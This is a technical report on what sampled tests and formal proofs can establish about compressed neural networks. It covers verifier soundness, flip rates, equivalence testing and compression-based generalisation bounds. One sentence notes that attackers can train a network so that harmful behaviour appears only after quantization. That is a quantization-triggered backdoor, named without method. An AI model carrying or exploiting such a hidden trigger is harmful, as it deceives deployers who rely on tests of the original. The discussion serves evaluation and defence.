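# What can be tested and what can be proved about compressed neural networks

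## Compression methods and the parts of a behavioural guarantee

Neural network compression means replacing a trained neural network with one that is smaller or needs less computation but should do the same job. Engineers compress networks to fit them into the memory of a phone or an aircraft computer, to make them faster, or to save energy. The compressed network is a different function from the original, and engineers usually check whether the difference matters by running both on a few thousand test inputs and comparing their scores. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, have tried to bound the difference on every input in a stated region. These two kinds of result support quite different claims, although people tend to summarise both as "the compressed network behaves like the original".

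### From the original network to the compressed one

Let f be the original network and g the compressed network made from it. Most proof methods assume a particular kind of network, typically a ReLU network, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and replaces every negative entry of the result by zero. With the notation of Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, lightly changed, the whole network is

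z₀ = x,  zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ),  f(x) = W_L z_{L−1} + b_L,

where ReLU(t) = max(0, t), L is the number of layers, and each entry of zₖ is the output of one neuron. A neuron is either off, with output zero, or it passes its weighted sum on unchanged. On any region of inputs where no neuron switches between the two states, f is therefore just a linear function plus a constant. The switching is what makes these networks hard to analyse.

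Pruning deletes weights or neurons. Deleting single weights sets some connections to zero but keeps every layer's shape. Structured pruning removes entire neurons, channels or layers, which ordinary hardware can exploit more easily, according to the survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). When pruning removes only weights or neurons, each surviving neuron of g still has a counterpart in f, and the surviving weights keep their values unless someone retrains the network. Li and colleagues use this correspondence to line up the two networks layer by layer, replacing each removed neuron with a dummy neuron that always outputs zero. They also write pruning as an optimisation problem that maximises the pruned network's accuracy on a dataset, subject to a budget, without reference to the outputs of f.

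Quantization stores each weight, and often each neuron's output, with fewer bits. Four bits allow sixteen distinct values. Quantization keeps all the neurons and connections of f and changes each weight only by a rounding error, so it preserves the most structure of the three methods. The weights correspond less closely to those of f after quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding while the network is still learning so that the weights adapt to it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that this can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy.

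In distillation, engineers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger network, the teacher. The student can have a different depth and width, and its internal parts need not correspond to the teacher's. The loss penalises only differences between the two networks' outputs on the training inputs.

Practitioners also mix the methods. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes a common recipe for language models, which prunes the original model to get a compact student, then trains that student with the original as its teacher. The student initially has a neuron-by-neuron match to f, but training then moves its weights with no stated limit on how far.

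In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) argue that verifying a pruned or distilled network g is of no use for verifying the original network f, because there is no formal link between them. They contrast compression with abstraction, which produces a smaller network together with a stated formal relation to the original. One way to get such a relation is bisimulation, which merges neurons that provably behave alike. Their argument seems right for distillation but a little too strong for pruning. Ordinary pruning doesn't provide a bound, but one could be built on the correspondence between the neurons of f and g.

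### Five parts of a guarantee

A claim about how g behaves has five parts: a reference, a relation, a domain, a quantifier and some assumptions. Published claims often leave one or two of them unstated.

The reference is whatever g has to match. It can be f itself, a set of correct labels, or a specification, meaning a written rule about outputs. For a claim about infinitely many inputs, f is the natural reference because it produces an output for every input, whereas only finitely many inputs have labels. However, g can match f perfectly and repeat all its mistakes. The field's standard language for verification questions could not express a comparison of two networks until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) added queries over several networks. Before that, a researcher with a general-purpose tool had to combine f and g into one large network that computes the difference of their outputs.

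A guarantee also includes the relation that must hold between g and the reference. This report often uses two relations between f and g. Under ε-equivalence, their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the domain. Under Top-1 equivalence, both networks give the highest score to the same class on every input in the domain. Comparing accuracies relates only totals, so two classifiers with identical accuracy can be wrong about different inputs.

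The domain is the set of inputs the claim covers. A test covers a finite set S, while a proof usually covers an infinite region D, most often a box in which each input coordinate ranges over an interval. Verification research commonly uses small boxes around a single image, so that every pixel can change slightly.

The quantifier is whether a claim holds for particular inputs, for most inputs or for all inputs. Li and colleagues define the last two. Their strict version requires |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x in D. Their relaxed version requires this only on a subset C of D that makes up at least a share γ of D's volume. They introduced the relaxed version because a single input, however rare, can make the strict one fail, and because that failure does not distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. These are fair objections, but measuring "most" by volume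 treats every point of D as equally likely. A network can meet the inequality on 99% of the volume and still deviate on many of the inputs that arise in use, if those inputs are concentrated in the remaining 1%.

The last part of a guarantee is its assumptions. A test result carries over to new inputs only if they resemble the tested ones. A proof is about a mathematical model of the network, which can differ from the software that runs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) observe that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round at every step.

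### Two claims that sound alike

Consider "accuracy fell by 0.3 points" and "outputs differ by at most 0.05 on this box". Both have real instances.

Von Rad and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, using a method called AWQ to store the weights in four bits. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 53.50% to 53.22%.

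The claim about outputs comes from Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*. They studied ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. They cut the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and tried to prove that, for given ranges of the inputs, the change shifted every output by less than 0.05. They succeeded on 123 of 142 problems.

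| Part | "Accuracy fell by 0.3 points" | "Outputs differ by at most 0.05 on this box" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | the correct answers | f |
| Relation | totals of correct answers differ by 0.3 percentage points | each output of g lies within 0.05 of the same output of f |
| Domain | a finite set of test questions | a box containing infinitely many inputs |
| Quantifier | these questions, on average | all inputs in the box |
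| Assumptions | questions met in use resemble the test questions | inputs met in flight lie in the box, and the onboard software computes what the proof modelled |

Neither claim implies the other, and each is weaker than it sounds. The 0.3-point figure for the language model was accurate, but it described only one set of science questions. When the mathematics problems of MATH-500 replace those questions and everything else stays fixed, the same compressed model drops from 30.20% to 22.00%.

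Even with the bound of 0.05, f and g can give different advice. ACAS Xu scores five manoeuvres, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and advises the one with the lowest score. Suppose f gives "weak left" a score of 0 and "weak right" 0.08. Compression could change these to 0.04 and 0.035. Both scores move by less than 0.05, but the advice switches to "weak right". The proof guarantees the same advice only where the lowest score is at least 0.1 below the next lowest. A proof over all inputs can therefore leave open whether a pilot would get the same advice, if it proves the wrong relation between f and g.

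The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list among the competition's 2026 benchmarks has 138 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the Llama model.

### A running example

A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to show how far these claims can come apart. Let D = [0, 1] and

f(x) = 0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.6·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.9).

Here x represents a sensor reading, and an alarm sounds when the output f(x) reaches 1.5. Up to x = 0.9, the third neuron is off and f(x) = x. Above 0.9, the neuron switches on and the output rises eleven times as steeply, reaching 2 at x = 1.

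Pruning the third neuron leaves g(x) = 0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.6·ReLU(x), which equals x on D. Whether a pruning method would remove that neuron depends on how it ranks neurons. A method that ranks them by the size of their outgoing weights would keep it, because its weight of 10 is by far the largest. A method that ranks them by their activity on sample data could well delete it first, since it outputs zero on every input in the finite set S = {0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9}.

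The two networks agree exactly on S, but at x = 1, f gives 2 and g gives 1. The alarm sounds from about x = 0.955 upwards using f (the solution of 11x − 9 = 1.5), but never sounds using g.

The two networks give identical outputs on every input in S. On D, they are ε-equivalent for ε = 1 and for no smaller ε. Their outputs differ by at most 0.05 on 90.5% of D, from 0 to 0.905, so g passes the relaxed test of Li and colleagues at ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The networks disagree about the alarm on roughly 4.5% of D, and these are all the readings the alarm is meant to detect.

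### Sound, complete, counterexample

A verifier is a program that takes one or more networks, a domain and a property, and tries to establish whether the property holds on the whole domain. A counterexample is an input in the domain on which the property fails. For the property "f and g differ by at most 0.05 on D", the input x = 1 is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm this by running both networks once on that input, but confirming a proof that a property holds is more complicated.

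The annual verification competition bases its rules on this asymmetry. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must prove it by producing an input, which the organisers then run through the network themselves. Tools gain 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also requires every counterexample the verifier returns to be genuine. Sampling alone cannot guarantee soundness. A program that checked the nine points of S and then reported "equivalent on D" would be unsound, even with exact arithmetic. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, also relies on sampling, but in a far more sophisticated way. It samples the domain, searches for extreme outputs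 near the most promising samples, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its description calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete. Interval arithmetic is a more useful example. It takes a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each output. Suppose the task is to prove that g never exceeds f by more than 0.5 on D, which is true because g never exceeds f at all. Interval arithmetic puts f between 0 and 2 and g between 0 and 1. It doesn't account for both networks receiving the same x, so these ranges allow f − g to be as low as −1, and the result is inconclusive.

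Boetius and colleagues describe a remedy called branch and bound, which splits the domain and tries again on each piece. On [0, 0.5] both outputs lie between 0 and 0.5, so f − g is at least −0.5. On [0.5, 1] the output of f is at least 0.5 and that of g is at most 1, which gives the same bound, so one split completes the proof. Interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the input region is a complete method, but it can take a very long time, and with a time limit the answer can again be "unknown". The 19 problems that Paulsen and colleagues did not prove were left undecided because either the tool's bounds were too loose or it reached the 30-minute limit.

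A verification algorithm can be sound on paper and still be coded incorrectly. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested for this by training 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods fail to find. Any verifier that reports "proved" on such a case has a bug. They found bugs in three well-established tools, including α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the 2026 competition. They also note that in the 2023 competition, one tool reported proofs for every case in a benchmark and no rival could produce a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how the tool used an external solver. Any guarantee that relies on a verifier therefore assumes that the verifier's code is correct.

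## What tests on sampled inputs establish

A tester who runs f and g on the same inputs needs no access to the weights, can test networks of any size, and checks the software that users will run. The conclusions they can draw from a good result depend on what they count and how they choose the inputs.

### Accuracy, agreement and flips

Suppose f and g answer the same n labelled questions. Let b be the number of questions that only f gets right, and c the number that only g gets right. The same run yields three measurements:

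- The change in accuracy from f to g is (c − b)/n.
- The flip rate is (b + c)/n, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two networks is right.
- The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which f and g give different answers. It equals the flip rate plus the share that both get wrong in different ways. Agreement is one minus this rate.

When there are only two possible answers, the flip rate and the disagreement rate are equal. The disagreement rate is the only one of the three measurements that can be computed without labels.

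Accuracy puts only loose limits on flips. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) derives these limits. If f and g have accuracies A and B, the share of questions both get right lies between max(0, A + B − 1) and min(A, B). Two networks that each score 60% could both be right on 20% to 60% of the questions, so the flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

The measurements in the same paper are less reliable than the algebra. Rababah and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and its 6-bit version were both right on 68.2% of a set of science questions. They call the remaining 31.8% a flip rate, but it includes questions both models got wrong. The accuracies they report, 80.8% for the original and 71.0% for the 6-bit version, imply a flip rate of 15.4%. Those accuracies are also odd, because the score falls by ten points between the original and the 8-bit version, then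 hardly changes down to three bits. Rounding should do more damage as the number of bits falls, so a difference in how they ran the original model seems more likely to have caused the drop.

### Which inputs pruning changes

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether pruning reduces accuracy about equally for every kind of input. They trained 30 networks from random starting weights at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they tested whether each class's accuracy changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. They also flagged every image for which the 30 compressed networks' most common label differed from that of the 30 uncompressed networks.

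| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Heavy pruning has a clear effect. The first row of pruned networks is much weaker evidence of one, because a test at the 5% level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes even when nothing has changed. Storing weights in 16 bits barely alters a network, yet it produced 58 shifted classes and 2,019 flagged images. The counts would probably be about the same without compression.

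The flagged images were already hard for uncompressed networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 images to 85 people, who judged that 20.05% of the flagged images and 8.90% of the others contained too little information to reach the official label. Fine distinctions, such as that between two kinds of crab, arose in 43.55% of the flagged images and 8.9% of the others. Some of the lost accuracy therefore concerns images whose official label is doubtful. The study also compares populations of separately trained networks, so it describes what pruning tends to do and doesn't measure how far a particular g departs from its own f.

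A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), looked at how pruning affects different groups of people. It trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, while blond people not labelled male made up 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by 49.54% relative to its value before pruning, and for older men it roughly doubled. For people not labelled male, the rate rose by 6.32%.

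These are relative increases from small numbers. The rate for men rose from 0.93% to about 1.39%, still below everyone else's starting rate of 4.12%. The opposite error, failing to recognise a blond person, rose by 8.41% for men and by 40.30% for everyone else. Total error rose by almost the same proportion in both groups, 24.49% and 24.67%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression consistently amplifies the unequal treatment of under-represented groups, but their table supports this only for the first kind of error. The table does show that a particular error can change greatly for a particular group even when total accuracy changes little.

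### Flips in compressed language models

Work on language models has examined changes in individual answers rather than in classes and groups. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the Llama 2 and Yi chat models with quantized and pruned versions on ten tasks. Quantization usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, reached 13.6%. Of the six quantization schemes, only the one that used 8-bit weights and left the neurons' outputs at 16 bits caused few flips. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, one 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the MMLU figures by 43%.

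Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because damage to a network would be expected to break more right answers than it repairs wrong ones, especially when three of the four options are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this gap averaged 0.758 on MMLU questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong, so small perturbations change wrong answers more easily. With 4-bit weights, 5.0% of that model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

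Suppose f is right on 60% of questions. Those rates then turn 3.0% of all answers from right to wrong and change another 5.3% that were already wrong. If a third of the latter land on the right option, the gain is 1.8 points, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points although 4.8% of answers have flipped between right and wrong. In practice the share is usually above a third, so the gains offset even more of the losses.

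Some flips occur without compression. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same uncompressed Llama-3.1 8B model twice on six benchmarks, then changed the serving software, the number of processors and the type of processor. These changes flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of scores, because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic. Any flip rate for a compressed model needs to be compared with that range. On the same benchmarks, 4-bit weights flipped 12.63% of scores and lowered accuracy by 1.73 points. An 8-bit floating-point version flipped 8.71% and did not change accuracy. A pruned and distilled version of the base model flipped 20.99% and lowered accuracy by 2.59 points.

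Agreement is also a poor guide to which of two good compressed models scores higher. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across each full collection, versions that more often chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original also scored better, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were −0.04 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Part of this result is built into the definition of the closest group, because its boundary was set where a related correlation stopped being significant. The underlying reason still holds, though, because if a share s of the flips are improvements, accuracy changes by the flip rate times (2s − 1), and the number of flips doesn't determine s.

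Disagreement between a model and its compressed copy can be estimated without counting the tokens on which they differ. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. For each next token, Felicio computed the total variation between the two models' predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign. The share of tokens on which the models' first choices differed was close to the average total variation. The ratio of that share to the average had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. This relationship is empirical, and the theoretical bound permits several times more disagreement. On computer code, the ratio fell below one for two models tested later. Felicio gave both models the same preceding text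 at every step, so the figures don't include how one changed word can change the rest of an answer.

Someone who wants the best small model for a task should measure accuracy on that task. Someone replacing f inside a system built and tested around f should instead measure how often the compressed model agrees with f, counting a disagreement even when the compressed model corrects one of f's mistakes. In distillation, too, a student can score well while often disagreeing with its teacher.

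### The bound from a clean test

Suppose a tester runs n inputs and finds no disagreement at all. Let p be the probability that a single input, drawn at random from some fixed distribution, produces a disagreement. If the draws are independent, the probability of n clean results is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is less than 0.05 whenever p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A tester who sees n clean results can therefore state, with 95% confidence,

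p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 95% confidence means that, whatever the true p is, a tester following this procedure will state a false bound at most 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n, because 0.05^(1/n) = e^(−ln 20/n) and ln 20 is about 3. It is 2.95% after 100 clean tests, about 0.3% after 1,000, and about 0.03% after 10,000. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean tests. One disagreement among 10,000 inputs raises the bound from 0.030% to about 0.047%.

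The formula does not depend on the size of the networks or the number of input coordinates, so the method still works for models far too large for any verifier to handle. "Disagreement" can mean any property that a tester can check on one input at a time, such as the outputs differing by more than 0.05.

In the running example, f and g differ by more than 0.05 on 9.5% of D. The chance that n uniform samples all miss this region is 0.905ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 31. For the same 95% chance of finding an input on which the two networks disagree about the alarm, n must be 65, because such inputs make up only about 4.5% of D. The formula doesn't apply to the nine points of S, which form a regular grid. Even nine random points would miss the 9.5% region with probability 41%, and if they all missed it, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the region covers at most 28% of D.

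The bound limits how often the networks differ, but not by how much. Suppose the third neuron of f contributed 10,000·ReLU(x − 0.9999) instead of 10·ReLU(x − 0.9). Then f and g would differ on only the top 0.01% of D, but the difference at x = 1 would still be 1. A test on 10,000 uniform samples would find no difference 37% of the time. The resulting bound, that at most 0.03% of inputs differ, would be correct, but the networks would be no closer to ε-equivalence than with the original neuron.

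A test on random inputs gives a much weaker guarantee for a small group of inputs than for the whole. If 0.85% of photographs show blond men, 10,000 random photographs include about 85 of them. Even if g agrees with f on all 10,000, it could still disagree with f on up to 3.5% of the photographs of blond men.

Three assumptions carry the bound, and practice can break each of them.

The tester has to fix f and g before drawing the samples. If a team tests twenty compressed versions and ships one that showed no failures, it has had twenty chances to pass a bad version by luck. It can correct for this by allowing each version a twentieth of the 5% error probability, which roughly doubles the bound to 6/n. No such simple correction exists if the team also used the test inputs to tune g.

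The draws have to be independent. Consecutive frames of a video and multiple questions about the same document are not independent, so ten thousand of them can carry only as much information as a few hundred independent draws.

The test inputs also have to come from the same distribution as the inputs met in use. If no region of inputs is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, the bound grows to at most 3K/n. If some inputs met in use could never occur in testing, K is infinite and there is no bound. Compressed networks can be especially sensitive to such changes in the inputs. When Hooker and colleagues ran their networks on blurred, noisy and foggy versions of the ImageNet photographs, the pruned networks lost more accuracy than the unpruned ones, and heavier pruning widened the gap.

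The bound gives no protection against an adversary, because it limits only the probability of drawing a bad input by chance, and an adversary can search for one. In the modified example, an attacker can send x = 1. Attackers can also train f so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, on inputs they choose. A bound on the volume of bad inputs in D, such as SimCert's relaxed guarantee, has the same limitation.

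### Testing for equivalence

Compressed language models rarely agree perfectly with their originals, so their makers usually claim that accuracy is "practically unchanged". There are two kinds of statistical test for such a claim, but only one can support it.

The more familiar kind of test checks for a difference. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of McNemar's 1947 test, which counts only flips. If compression has not changed the true accuracy, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, one for each flip. Storing Llama-3.1 8B's working memory in 8 bits flipped about 2,280 of 25,282 scores, with roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains. A fair coin tossed that many times would give such an uneven split in about 2 of every 100,000 trials. The test can therefore detect real damage even when accuracy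 drops by only 0.79 points.

But a difference may exist even when a test of this kind finds none. With 50 questions, the test can detect only very large differences. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the change is small. The tester first declares a margin m, the largest change in accuracy they would regard as immaterial, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true change is at least m in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a loss of m and one against a gain of m, which amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m.

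Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many questions this takes. For each question, record +1 if only g is right, −1 if only f is right, and 0 otherwise. If the true change in accuracy is zero, the variance of this score equals the flip rate r. The required number of questions is then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · r / m².

Halving the margin quadruples n. The difficulty of the questions affects n only through r. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression flips fewer of its answers. If the scores of f and g were treated as two separate samples, ignoring that both answered the same questions, the typical requirement would rise from 1,855 items to 7,722.

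These sample sizes give a 60% chance of success when the true change is zero, not the 80% that Singh describes. The estimate has to stay clear of both limits, and with these sample sizes it fails at each limit 20% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises every required sample size by 39%. The table shows both sets of sample sizes for a margin of two points.

| Benchmark | Typical flip rate | Items required according to Singh | Items for a true 80% chance |
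|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| all benchmarks pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

Even these figures are minimums. If the true change is not zero, the test needs more items, and the number required grows without limit as the change approaches the margin.

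Two models can pass an equivalence test on accuracy while disagreeing on many individual answers, because the test compares only their totals. If compression changed 17% of all answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right, the compressed model would still pass with a margin of two percentage points and around 7,400 questions. If g is meant to replace f, the tester should also bound how often they disagree.

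### The August 2026 audit

Singh also examined how well published claims meet this standard. The audit collected 17 claims that a compressed language model is as good as its original, or negligibly worse. Seven came from papers introducing compression methods, seven from official model cards or blog posts, and three from documents by makers of serving software. One was excluded because the sentence recorded for it did not appear in its source, which left 16.

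None of the 16 declared a margin in advance. Ten made the claim only in words, such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards. None released item-by-item results for the tasks their claims covered, although three released them for other tasks. Outsiders therefore can't run the paired test on any of these claims, however many questions the original evaluation included.

Singh could not judge whether the evaluation was large enough for five of the sixteen claims. Four lacked necessary information, such as the number of questions or the original model's score, and one concerned the quality of image captions, which are not individually scored as right or wrong. Of the remaining eleven, ten had enough questions for a margin of two points. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the widely used quantization method GPTQ, had 1,838 questions but needed 2,010.

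That makes the sample sizes look better than the reporting, but the count of undersized evaluations is uncertain. No source stated its flip rate, so Singh used typical values from other evaluations, and a slightly lower value would have made the GPTQ paper's sample large enough. The correction from 60% to 80% has the opposite effect, raising that paper's required sample size to about 2,780 and perhaps making some of the other ten samples too small. Singh discloses that the count also went from one to five to four and back to one as the reading of the audit's own rules was revised. The findings about missing margins and missing data don't depend on this count. Sixteen claims are too few to estimate how common these faults are elsewhere, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

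The typical flip rates come from a second part of the work, which used public records to compile 1,707 comparisons between an original and a compressed model on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were exactly equal, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, 17.17% of the 198 questions went from right to wrong after compression and another 17.17% went from wrong to right. The median flip rate was 4.8% for newer compressed models, all released by a single vendor, and 13.7% for 2023 models quantized by volunteers. But for 77.7% of the newer comparisons and 69.2% of the older ones, the test was too small either to show equivalence within two points or to detect a difference.

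The third part was a controlled experiment comparing two compressed models. Singh quantized Qwen2.5-7B to four bits with GPTQ and with AWQ, and ran both versions on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, so Singh repeated the process with five different samples, giving both methods the same one each time. GPTQ averaged 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. Only the GPTQ version was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the AWQ version on 8.54%, which makes a flip rate of 17.66%. At that rate, Singh's formula gives 2,730 as the number of problems needed to show equivalence within two points, but a true 80% chance of showing it takes about 3,780.

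Singh chose this case because it is easy to read, and it is the most extreme of the experiment's eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, changing only the sample of text reversed which method scored higher. If one compression method beats another by half a point of accuracy in a single run, the difference may be due to the sample that was drawn.

The scoring software can affect measured accuracy more than compression does. Singh rescored the same outputs from an uncompressed model, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

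### Generalisation bounds from compression

Compression also appears in mathematical theorems about how well a network performs on new data. This research began by asking why neural networks do well on examples they have never seen, even though they often have far more weights than training examples and could simply memorise their training data. If a network can be compressed into a short description with little loss of performance, it can't have memorised very much.

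The argument takes three steps. For a single network fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that n independent examples give a misleading picture. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But training picks g after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every network that could have come out. The second step therefore fixes a code in advance that assigns each possible network a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If g has a code of |g| bits, the argument allows it a failure probability of α·2^(−|g|), and for such a code these allowances add up to at most α. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the allowance and solving for t completes the proof. With probability at least 1 − α, every network g satisfies

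R(g) ≤ R̂(g) + √((|g| ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2n),

where R(g) is the true error rate and R̂(g) is the error rate on the n training examples. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the version for a finite set of possible networks, in which the logarithm of their number takes the place of |g| ln 2. To measure |g| in practice, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes quantizing the weights, running the result through an ordinary lossless file compressor and counting the bits.

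Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, gave the idea its best-known form. Suppose that on every training input each output of g lies within t of the same output of f, and that g has q weights, each taking one of r values. Then there are r^q possible networks, and the error rate of g is at most

L̂_t(f) + O(√(q log r / n)).

Here L̂_t(f) is the share of training examples on which f fails to score the correct class more than t above all others. The argument needs a lead of 2t rather than t, since two scores can each move by t in opposite directions. To show that such a g exists, Arora and colleagues injected random noise into one layer of a trained image classifier and found that it faded as it passed through the later layers. Rounding errors that behave like this noise should fade too, which permits much coarser compression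 than a worst-case calculation that multiplies the error at every layer would allow.

Turning the theorem into useful numbers proved hard. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained an upper limit of 96.5% on the error rate for ImageNet. This improved on earlier limits, which exceeded 100%, but it was only slightly below the 99.9% error rate of random guessing. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the limit to 94.1% with a network compressed to 46.3 kilobytes. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), the 2022 work combined quantization with training in a low-dimensional subspace, so that a few numbers determine all the weights.

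The same 2022 paper got a much better result on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. It compressed a network to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, and proved an error rate of at most 11.55%. For a code of that length, the simple formula above would add about 13 points to the training error, so the paper's sharper inequality noticeably lowers the bound.

Code length is a serious obstacle for language models. Eight billion weights at four bits each take 32 billion bits, and the simple formula then needs more than a trillion independent examples to bring the added term down to ten percentage points. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used much stronger compression to obtain bounds for models of over 800 million parameters. However, the compressed models with useful bounds wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as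 Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). That paper gets many more data points by counting individual tokens instead of whole documents, and obtains bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proved bounds that become tighter as models and training data grow together, partly because larger models lose less to quantization. *Requential Coding* (2026) used a more efficient code to improve on bounds derived from 4-bit GPTQ.

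These bounds are weak certificates. A tester with 10,000 fresh labelled digits can use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the true error to about 1.2 points above the observed error, whatever the size of the network. Arora and colleagues concede that held-out data easily settles the practical question and say that they aim to understand why networks generalise. *Position* (2025) argues that the tightest bounds may not serve even that aim. Real networks often make almost no errors on their training data, while the heavily compressed networks used to derive the bounds make many, so a tight bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network works. The paper also found that the measured complexity hardly changed as the training set grew.

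The theorems bound the average error of g over the distribution that produced the training data. They don't bound the error on any single input, and they depend on f only through its training performance, if at all. In the running example, with uniform inputs and the alarm decisions of f as the correct labels, g never sounds the alarm and so is wrong on about 4.5% of inputs. A theorem that bounds its error rate at 5% would hold even though g misses every alarm.

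A bound for g also does not automatically apply to f. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, developed a framework that extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues (2018) to the original network. Arora and colleagues mention a more direct route, which is to show that f and g have similar loss at every point of the domain and not just on the training set, but sampled inputs are not enough to show this.

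## Bisimulation between neurons

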